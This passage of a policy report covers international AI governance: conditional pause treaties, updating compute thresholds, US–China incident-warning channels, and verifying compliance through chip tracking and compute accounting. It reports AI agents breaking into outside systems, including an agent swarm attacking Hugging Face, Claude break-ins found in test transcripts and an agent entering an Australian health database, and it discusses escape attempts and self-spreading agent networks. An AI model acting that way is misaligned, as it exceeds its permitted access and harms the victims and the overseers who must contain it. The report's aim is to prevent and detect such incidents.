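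The campaign left its list open, which attracted people who would never have signed the same list. But this left the hardest part of the work to governments, which had not agreed on any lines by early December 2026. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems as part of the framework he wants within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

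### Waiting for evidence of danger

In a conditional treaty, the most expensive duties begin only when evaluations show danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They let governments sign the same text while disagreeing about the risk. If a pause would cost a country $100 billion, and its ministers see a 5% chance that tests will ever require one, they may put the expected cost of the commitment at about $5 billion. A more worried government gets that country's promise to pause if tests show the danger it fears.

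A promise to act on future evidence could help when the two main powers are far apart, because it commits a sceptical president to less than a ban does. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

But the design gives great power to whoever runs the tests. A finding by one country's institute could halt a project worth billions in another, and each government would have a reason to pressure its own institute. It is also unclear which institution would represent China. The 2024 proposal lists China among the countries with a safety institute, while the 2025 paper found five Chinese institutions that shared the work.

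The rule for combining the institutes' findings matters a lot. Suppose each institute has an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for ordering a pause | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two institutes must find danger | 64% | 1% |
| Either of two institutes is enough | 96% | 19% |
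| Two of three institutes must find danger | 90% | 3% |

A third tester that both sides trust would therefore be worth a long negotiation. It helps less if the institutes use the same methods, because they tend to make the same mistakes, and it doesn't help at all if they vote as their governments tell them.

The 2024 proposal suggested a numerical standard for the institutes. Developers could build more general systems if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the proposal describes as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. (The 2025 paper cites an American goal of keeping the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 0.01% a year, which is five times higher.) Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. To support a limit of 0.002% by observation alone, a developer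 would need about 150,000 years of representative use, added up across copies of a model, with no loss of control. The conditional treaty would therefore become a ban if the institutes applied the standard strictly, and the number would add little if they relied on their own judgement instead.

The pause may also come too late. One reader of the 2024 proposal asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. Scher and colleagues argue that states have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, states would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. The model might also speed up AI research enough for developers to get around hardware limits. Meanwhile, chips would keep spreading, and governments might build secret facilities.

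A treaty can allow for delay by setting its trigger below the danger level. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.5-fold in six months. If testing a model, arguing about the result and halting development take six months, the trigger has to be at about 29% of the effective compute at which the danger begins. If they take a year, it has to be at about 8%. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so negotiators could not use these figures directly, but each extra month of argument would still require a lower trigger.

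Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only in a crisis. A conditional treaty would at least give governments an agreed plan if a crisis came. But the country with the leading model would have the most to lose then, and it could dispute the test or leave the treaty.

The proposal answers some of these objections. It argues that a breakthrough could come suddenly, so states need a framework before it arrives. It also argues that an immediate pause would give up benefits for no reason, because all existing AI was "far below loss of control level". That claim dates from 2024 and is less convincing after the incidents of summer 2026, although METR still thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. On the testers' power, the proposal replies that someone has to judge how close is too close,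 and that public institutes are better placed to do it than the companies.

The conditional treaty's best answer to the problem of delay is in its 2025 version, which uses compute to trigger testing and test results to trigger a pause. Governments would have to build a testing system, and developers would have to open their models to it, long before anyone found a danger. This would remove much of the delay. It would also remove a perverse incentive, since a developer whose duties began only after a bad result would have a reason not to look for one. It would not help with a danger that the tests failed to detect.

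MIRI admits that the political will for its proposed agreement does not exist, and suggests building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The two groups could therefore support many of the same first steps. They would start to disagree if models kept passing the tests while becoming more capable.

### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that accept it, so amending a threshold in the main text could leave countries following different limits. Drafters usually put such details in a technical annex with an easier procedure for changes. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model.

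To amend the convention's main text, a majority of all the parties must vote in favour at a special conference, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Technical changes to its annexes, including its lists of chemicals, follow a different route:

1. A party sends a proposal to the head of the convention's organisation, who has 60 days to assess its consequences.
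2. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, an executive council of 41 states makes a recommendation.
3. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the parties have approved it. If one objects, a conference of all the parties decides.
4. The change normally takes effect for everyone 180 days after the organisation announces the approval.

No party has to ratify the change, and a single objection can't block it. But even an uncontested proposal can take about a year. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, new controls on that family of chemicals took 27 months to come into force. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall about twelvefold over those 27 months.

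AI governance proposals therefore include faster ways to update thresholds. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think a revision might be necessary every couple of months. In both MIRI-linked texts, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A majority of the council could approve the change in the older text, whereas in the newer one either the United States or China could let it expire by withholding approval.

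The treaty could also specify the decline in advance. The threshold could fall threefold every year unless the parties agreed to hold it, so a state that wanted to keep an outdated limit would need the others' consent. The chosen rate could be wrong, however. If the true rate were twofold, the threshold would be more than three times too strict after three years; if the true rate were fivefold, the threshold would be more than four times too loose. An expert body could correct the rate each year using results from the monitored training runs. Both MIRI-linked texts provide for using evaluations this way.

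Governments may object that such changes are not really technical. Lowering a limit from 10^26 to 10^25 could make a company's next product illegal, and a parliament that had approved the first number might reasonably expect a vote on the second. A compromise would let experts raise or lower a threshold by up to a set factor, perhaps three, and leave larger changes to ministers. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting two thirds of its parties, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, tighten existing controls for everyone.

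A treaty that halts development also needs terms for restarting it, and the drafts are much less exact about these. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They quantify none of these conditions, and either the United States or China could block the decision to lift the restrictions. A treaty could instead fix the length of the halt at the start and give a new organisation that long to write the conditions for restarting. Its experts would know more about the models than today's negotiators do, but the companies waiting to restart would have a strong incentive to lobby them.

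## Warning other governments of AI incidents

Governments may need years to agree on thresholds and pauses, but they could agree much sooner to warn each other when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Such a promise limits nobody's development and needs no inspectors, and even rivals and governments that reject global rules on AI can make it. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the two countries need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities and do not have to trust each other first.

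However, a government can pass on only what it knows, and it usually depends on a company to tell it.

### From a company's logs to a foreign government

A warning has to get through five steps:

1. The developer notices that its system has done something dangerous.
2. The developer tells its own government.
3. That government checks the report and decides whether to warn anyone abroad.
4. The foreign government receives the message and works out who is at risk.
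5. It alerts its own companies, which protect their systems.

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a warning gets through about 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 80% per step, it gets through about 33% of the time.

If a developer that noticed an incident also had an even chance of getting the foreign companies to act by warning them directly, the 59% would rise to about 75%. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported in September that American officials meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. But Lim and Kok name the lack of private-sector involvement as a key gap in the American proposal.

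### Who knew about the incidents of summer 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 show how such news travels when no agreement exists.

| When | What happened | Who had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, whose staff tried to fight off the attack, and OpenAI, which had the agents' records |
| By August | Anthropic searched its test transcripts and found three break-ins by Claude | Anthropic |
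| August | Anthropic's staff found a fourth while preparing transcripts for METR | Anthropic |
| September | Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database | OpenAI and the Australian government |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, using disclosures by both companies and METR's investigation | Anyone who read it |
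| 23 September | The Security Council discussed the risks | All its members |

A company or a victim made each of these incidents public. Governments may have warned each other privately, but no agreement on AI required them to.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had evidence from the start. A victim can see that someone has broken in without knowing who, but a developer can match the break-in to its own records. A warning system should therefore also let one government ask another whether an intruder came from one of its companies.

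The Anthropic break-ins posed a different problem because the evidence went unnoticed in the company's own files until somebody searched them. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that doesn't look for incidents therefore won't miss a deadline, so a reporting duty is weak unless the company must also monitor its systems.

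The Australian case suggests that warnings may be most valuable for keeping governments from mistaking an accident for espionage. An agent that enters a foreign government's database looks much like a spy. If the agent in this case had come from a Chinese laboratory, officials in Canberra might well have suspected the Chinese state. A prompt warning that a company had lost control of a test could have prevented a diplomatic crisis, even if it came too late to protect the data.

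### Seventeen days

If a Californian developer takes the full 15 days that state law allows to report an incident after discovering it, and the US government then takes two days to clear a message for another country, that country learns of the incident on day 17. The table repeats this calculation for the shorter limits in state law and for the Hugging Face attack.

| Company's time limit | With two days for clearance | If OpenAI had discovered the attack on 9 July | If it had discovered the attack on 13 July |
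|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Day 17 | 26 July | 30 July |
| 72 hours | Day 5 | 14 July | 18 July |
| 24 hours, for imminent danger to life | Day 3 | 12 July | 16 July |

A warning would have come before the attack ended only if the 24-hour limit had applied and the attack had been discovered on the first day. The limit would not have applied, because the attack put nobody's life in danger.

The delay matters more if an incident spreads. Amodei fears that agents could build a lasting network of hijacked computers. If such a network doubled in size every day, it would be 32 times as large after five days and about 131,000 times as large after 17. A real network would run out of vulnerable machines well before day 17, but by then defenders would have few uninfected machines left to protect.

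Seventeen days may be an underestimate, because the company sends its report to a Californian agency that has no deadline for passing it to Washington. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack at all.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to launch the talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) stressed in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

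On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's state news agency said only that the two men had talked about AI. Stanciuc noted that Bessent described the mechanism as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea, and the talks had left out export controls on chips, the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss.

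Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says that the two countries "established" a dialogue on super intelligence, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), used almost the same words about the channel, but called the subject AI and put the next exchange "in November". Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the different names probably matter little. It matters more that both governments promised to create a channel and neither claimed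 to have one.

The channel was still a plan in November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), China's account of a 6 November call between He and Bessent, doesn't mention AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that each country would use the channel to warn the other promptly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

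Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

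| Item | First proposed or discussed | Announced | In operation by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | May, by both leaders | September, by both governments | Partly: the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether that was the promised November exchange |
| Incident channel | 20 September, by the United States | September, by both governments | No launch announced |
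| Comparing tests of advanced models | 10 November, by Bessent | As an American expectation only | No exchange announced |
| Humans in military decisions | November, in Shenzhen | 20 November, by Bessent | No method explained |

All of these are political commitments at most. The United States and China, for example, have agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents. At the time of writing, they had not publicly said who would answer it or what would count as an incident. An official briefing a minister should therefore describe the hotline as planned.

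### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

The closest existing treaty is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and the Swedes soon worked out that the contamination had come from outside. Soviet officials at first denied any knowledge of an accident, then announced it that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

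Governments then moved fast. Experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in July and finished a draft by mid-August. States adopted the convention on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the accident. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on the same subject in 1985. Few governments had paid much attention to the guidelines until the accident. AI officials could likewise draft a text now, even if their governments might not want it until after a disaster.

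The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must then send details such as the accident's cause, its expected course and the weather, and answer requests for more information. Every party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is available at all hours.

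The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but states may report them voluntarily. The five nuclear powers of the time, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, said they would.

The convention has about 130 parties, and its record is mixed. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan was in touch with the IAEA from the first day, but other governments complained that its information was slow and incomplete. The agency's head flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for more.

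A worse failure came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, too thin to harm anyone there. No state reported an accident. In 2019 Olivier Masson and dozens of other scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals and named the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia as the probable source. Russia denied any accident there.

The convention has been more successful at getting governments to prepare. The IAEA and its members regularly test their contact points and hold a large joint exercise every few years, so officials know whom to call. Since 1990 governments have also had a common scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, which lets them describe an accident's severity quickly without arguing over the wording.

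An AI convention would be harder to operate than a nuclear one in two ways. First, a stolen password or a copied file might leave no trace that a foreign government could find, whereas any country with detectors can find radiation that crosses its border, even if no government admits the accident. Second, a government may not know that an AI company is testing the model that gets out. Nuclear operators run licensed plants at known addresses, and their regulators usually have staff who can inspect them.

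### Choices in designing a warning

The main threshold in the state laws, a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, is far too high for deciding which incidents to warn other governments about. But a definition that is too broad would make the important warnings hard to find. Suppose companies report 1,000 incidents a year to their government, and ten of them could harm another country. If officials pass on nine of those ten and mistakenly pass on 5% of the rest, the other government gets about 58 warnings, of which only 15% matter. If officials mistakenly pass on only 1% of the rest, it gets about 19 warnings, and nearly half of them matter.

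The World Health Organization handles a similar problem with questions instead of a number. Under its International Health Regulations, officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing the event. For AI, the questions might be:

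- Has the system entered, or tried to enter, a computer in another country?
- Is it still running, or could it have copied itself?
- Could other developers' models do the same thing?
- Might another government mistake it for a deliberate attack?

The Hugging Face attack would have met this test. The company is French-American, and other developers' models soon turned out to have broken into outside systems too.

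**Near misses.** When a company's safeguards stop an AI's attempt to escape, other developers may learn as much as they would from a successful escape, but seldom does anyone need to act immediately. Governments could exchange monthly or quarterly summaries of near misses and keep the urgent channel for events that threaten another country. The summaries would have to be precise enough to be useful, and companies will resist sharing that much detail.

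**Time limits.** The EU's cybersecurity rules for important industries, known as NIS2, require a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The first warning can be brief and may turn out to be wrong. An AI agreement could copy these stages. If a company had 24 hours to tell its government, and that government had another 24 hours to forward a standard form, the other state would know by day 2 instead of day 17. This would require national laws with a shorter deadline than California's.

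Clearing a warning will probably take more than two days, because it has to go through intelligence agencies, lawyers and the company. The governments could agree in advance on a few items that need no clearance, such as the time of the incident, the kind of system affected, whether the agent is still running, signs that defenders should look for, and a telephone number. None of these would reveal a model's weights or how the company trained it.

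Warning another government about a flaw that nobody has fixed is harder. If an AI agent found a new way into widely used software, a warning that described it would show the other country's hackers how to break in. The notifying government could tell the software's maker first and send the other government the technical details once a fix is ready, but until then it would be asking a rival to accept a vague warning.

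Agreements on AI incident warnings will probably exclude military systems. In September the Chinese and American armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's foreign ministry. If either country's military AI went wrong, officials might argue over whether to use the military channel or the one for AI incidents, so the agreements should specify which.

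A company that expects a lawsuit or a government that expects sanctions has good reason not to report an AI incident. Aviation offers a partial solution. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the purpose of accident investigations is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. An AI agreement could provide that a warning is not an admission of liability and that the recipient may use it only for defence. The agreement should not stop victims from suing, because a company could then escape responsibility for a serious break-in by reporting it.

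No treaty clause can stop the recipient's spies from reading a warning about an AI incident. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed favoured talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read this reasoning, and may decide to say as little as possible.

A channel between the United States and China would not automatically have carried a warning to Australia, or to France, whose government took up the Hugging Face case. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the arrangement could set a precedent for other countries. A central office like the IAEA's would reach more countries, but the United States may object to another international body, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

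### The case against relying on warnings

Sceptics first point out that earlier lines of communication have worked badly. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The telephones worked on both occasions, but refusing to talk can be a way for Chinese leaders to show anger or gain time to decide what to say.

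Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, has a stake in this argument because it is developing a crisis communications system, but the IAEA's exercises also support their point. Technical staff who exchange messages every week about small matters are more likely to answer in a crisis than a minister who has to decide whether answering looks weak. A channel between computer emergency teams, with a separate line for leaders, would therefore be more robust than a line between leaders alone.

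Mistrust is a deeper problem. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent's proposal, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese developer accused of this would hardly want its mistakes passed on to the same agencies.

A government that had ordered a cyberattack could claim that a company's AI agent had escaped and carried it out, and its message would look the same as an honest one. The recipient should therefore give little weight to a bare denial. It has more reason to believe a sender that stops the agent, hands over records that match the victim's own, and lets an outside evaluator examine the company. A false claim would have to pass all of these checks, and a government that made several false claims would soon find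 that others no longer believed its true warnings.

False alarms could also do harm during a military crisis, when each side is looking for signs of an attack. The best protection is for senders to state how confident they are in each message and to correct mistakes quickly. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union judged that an alarming message was less dangerous than leaving the other side to guess, and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

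Governments may still stay silent about incidents, but incentives can partly prevent this. Suppose that admitting an incident causes a government 1 unit of embarrassment, while getting caught hiding it causes 5. The government does better to admit the incident if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. After Chernobyl, with radiation detectors all over Europe, the chance was close to 100%. For an AI incident, it depends on how well victims keep records and whether evaluators and employees inside the company are free to speak. A state that wants honest warnings from a rival should therefore spend money on its own defences, since good records make concealment riskier. Getting caught must also have real consequences, and Russia seems to have suffered very little for the ruthenium cloud.

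Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers a notification mechanism an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubts that it would do much to reduce competition. Supporters can accept this, because a warning system is meant to limit the damage from a race, not to stop it. Harjani also questions whether the US and Chinese governments would use the mechanism effectively. They could begin to find out before any accident by exchanging test messages, as operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow do every hour.

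## Verifying that states and companies comply

A government can share a warning about an AI incident even if it doubts that its rival will do the same. But a state that limits training by its own developers needs to know whether its rival is doing so too, and it can't confirm this from the reports that the rival's companies file with their own government.

The government may want to hide the same things as the company. A leading developer might supply the armed forces, or give the country an advantage the government doesn't want to lose. In an extreme case, the Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 while Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines, secretly developed biological weapons for it on a huge scale. Even if Biopreparat reported accurately to the Soviet government, its reports could not have reassured the United States.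 Western governments learned much of the truth from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

An honest government has a related problem, because its rival can't tell its reports from dishonest ones.

### Companies as inspected parties

Developers now have considerable control over what outsiders learn. Anthropic, for example, invited METR into its offices and can require redactions. A treaty with inspections would remove much of that control.

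A state that joined an AI treaty would need a law requiring its companies to keep records and admit foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. In the United States, government officials accompany the inspectors to private plants and can seek a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. If every country claimed similar exceptions for AI, inspectors might see only what each government was willing to show them.

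A developer would have to keep records of all its large training runs, including failed and secret ones, for inspectors it had not chosen. It could argue that an inspector did not need to see a particular document, but it could not edit the inspectors' findings. In return, it would reasonably want penalties for inspectors who leaked its secrets.

Inspectors who found a forbidden training run would also have to work out whether the culprit was the developer, a customer renting its computers, or the government itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at who reported the violation. A government or cloud company can usually notice a violation on its own territory before a foreign inspector does, so its silence may suggest that it was involved. National reporting laws would therefore help an innocent government show that it was not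 involved.

### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

1. the declared work happened as described
2. that work followed the rules
3. the declared data centres did no other large job
4. nobody has a large undeclared data centre, or enough scattered chips to do the same work

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at three of the tasks and a 30% chance at the fourth, a state that knew these odds could cheat with only a 30% chance of being caught.

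The paper then describes six layers of verification. In principle, each layer could do all four tasks alone, so the others would serve as backups.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep records of their own work and sign them digitally | A state might break the security, or distrust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
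| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | A secret project may employ only loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

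If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and the layers failed independently, the cheat would get past all of them less than 2% of the time. In practice, their failures would be linked. For instance, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Baker and colleagues think the last three layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. A capable state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

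### What works now and what needs research

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long each method would take to design and introduce.

| Step | Method | Time | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
| Inspection | Counting chips and checking their identities | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
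| Inspection | Joint monitoring of whatever enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years | No major obstacle |
| Accounting for use | Comparing verified work with the chips' capacity | Under 1 year | Some innovation needed |
| Accounting for use | Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
| Models and records | Re-running samples of a training run | 1 to 5 years | Some innovation needed |
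| Models and records | Proving that the tested model is the one in use | 1 to 4 years | Some innovation needed |
| People | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
| Intelligence | Satellite images | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
| Several steps | Secure monitoring hardware attached to each chip | 2 to 5 years | Some innovation needed |

These estimates assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call that assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. The estimated times start when a serious effort begins, so the harder methods may be no closer now than when Scher and Thiergart wrote two years ago.

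Researchers who reviewed methods for verifying compliance found that most were not ready. They were hopeful mainly because inspectors with enough physical access can often verify compliance without advanced technology. A state that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to give foreign inspectors more access than if it waited for better equipment.

### Finding the chips

A declaration would begin with a list of AI chips, their owners and their locations. New chips are easier to list than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Officials could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

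Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Officials could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

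Inspectors can check a declared site by looking for a random sample of its chips. If 2,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 150 randomly chosen ones from the full list would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and joint control of the doors could cover the time between visits.

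Inspectors can't count chips at an undeclared site until somebody finds it. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to spot because they look more like ordinary buildings, and how much that matters depends on the treaty's threshold. The table assumes that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed.

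| Chips at the site | Can satellites find it, if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Seldom | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | No | 290 days | 79 years |

A treaty that banned only training above 10^26 operations could rely heavily on satellites, because a site too small for them to detect would need most of a year or longer to exceed the limit. MIRI proposes a ban above 10^24, which a site just too small to detect could exceed in about three days. Its draft text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but they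 would fit in a single server rack, so inspectors would have to enforce the rule against very small collections of chips.

The 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection comes from a single study of public information. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a state could make the search harder by concealing a site. A developer might also train one model across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings.

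### Accounting for the chips' work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out what the chips were used for. In compute accounting, the operator declares the work it ran, and inspectors subtract the declared work they have confirmed from the chips' total output. The operator passes if the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a state declares a data centre like the one in the earlier example of a company's pre-training report. Its 100,000 chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days and performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

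The state also declares one training run of 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The remaining 2.1 × 10^26, about two thirds of the total, must have gone to other work, such as customer queries, research experiments or failed training runs. The operator has to declare this work too, and inspectors have to confirm enough of it that the unexplained part couldn't hide a violation.

The 40% figure is uncertain because chips often wait for data or for each other. If inspectors can establish only that it was between 30% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The size of the declared run is also uncertain, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations that actually took 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, the declared run of 10^26 operations considered here would have taken 1.5 ×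 10^26.

| Actual speed, as a share of the maximum | Total operations | Left to explain if the run took 1.0 × 10^26 | Left to explain if it took 1.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

The unexplained amount ranges from 0.8 to 2.9 × 10^26. An honest operator may be unable to account for that much, and a dishonest one could conceal work by attributing it to inefficiency.

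At this site, each percentage point of uncertainty about the chips' speed represents 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Even if everything else were certain, inspectors would need to know the speed to within about 13 percentage points to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations, and to within about an eighth of a point to rule out one of 10^24. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to leave significant margins of error, so compute accounting works much better for high thresholds than for low ones.

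Sensors can help narrow down what chips were used for. If a declared computing job took longer or used more electricity than it should have, the chips may have been doing something else at the same time. Inspectors with access to a permitted job's code could also watch the job run, record its pattern of power use, and later check only that the pattern stayed the same.

Another method, which avoids most of the arithmetic, is for an operator to divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer written questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Operators could do this with existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. But the slow connections might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and better methods of training over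 them could make the limits useless.

### Checking models and training records

An operator could keep a full record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier would rerun random segments and check whether the results matched the record. If a tenth of the segments were false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. The verifier would need far less computing than the original run, and could learn almost anything about the model from the same record. But Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might fabricate records that pass this check, so verifiers would need further tests to detect fakes.

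The records contain nearly everything a rival would want to steal, so the two sides would need a computer they both trusted to check them. The verifier could supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state controlled what information left the building. Nobody has yet built such a facility for checks between rival powers.

When a treaty sets duties based on a model's abilities, inspectors also have to know that the model they test is the one in use. A secure chip can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test, and another while the model is in use. If the model is the same, the two should match. Scher and Thiergart thought this problem was nearly solved in theory, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state. Even if the fingerprints match, the test may have failed to bring out the model's abilities.

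### Employees and intelligence agencies

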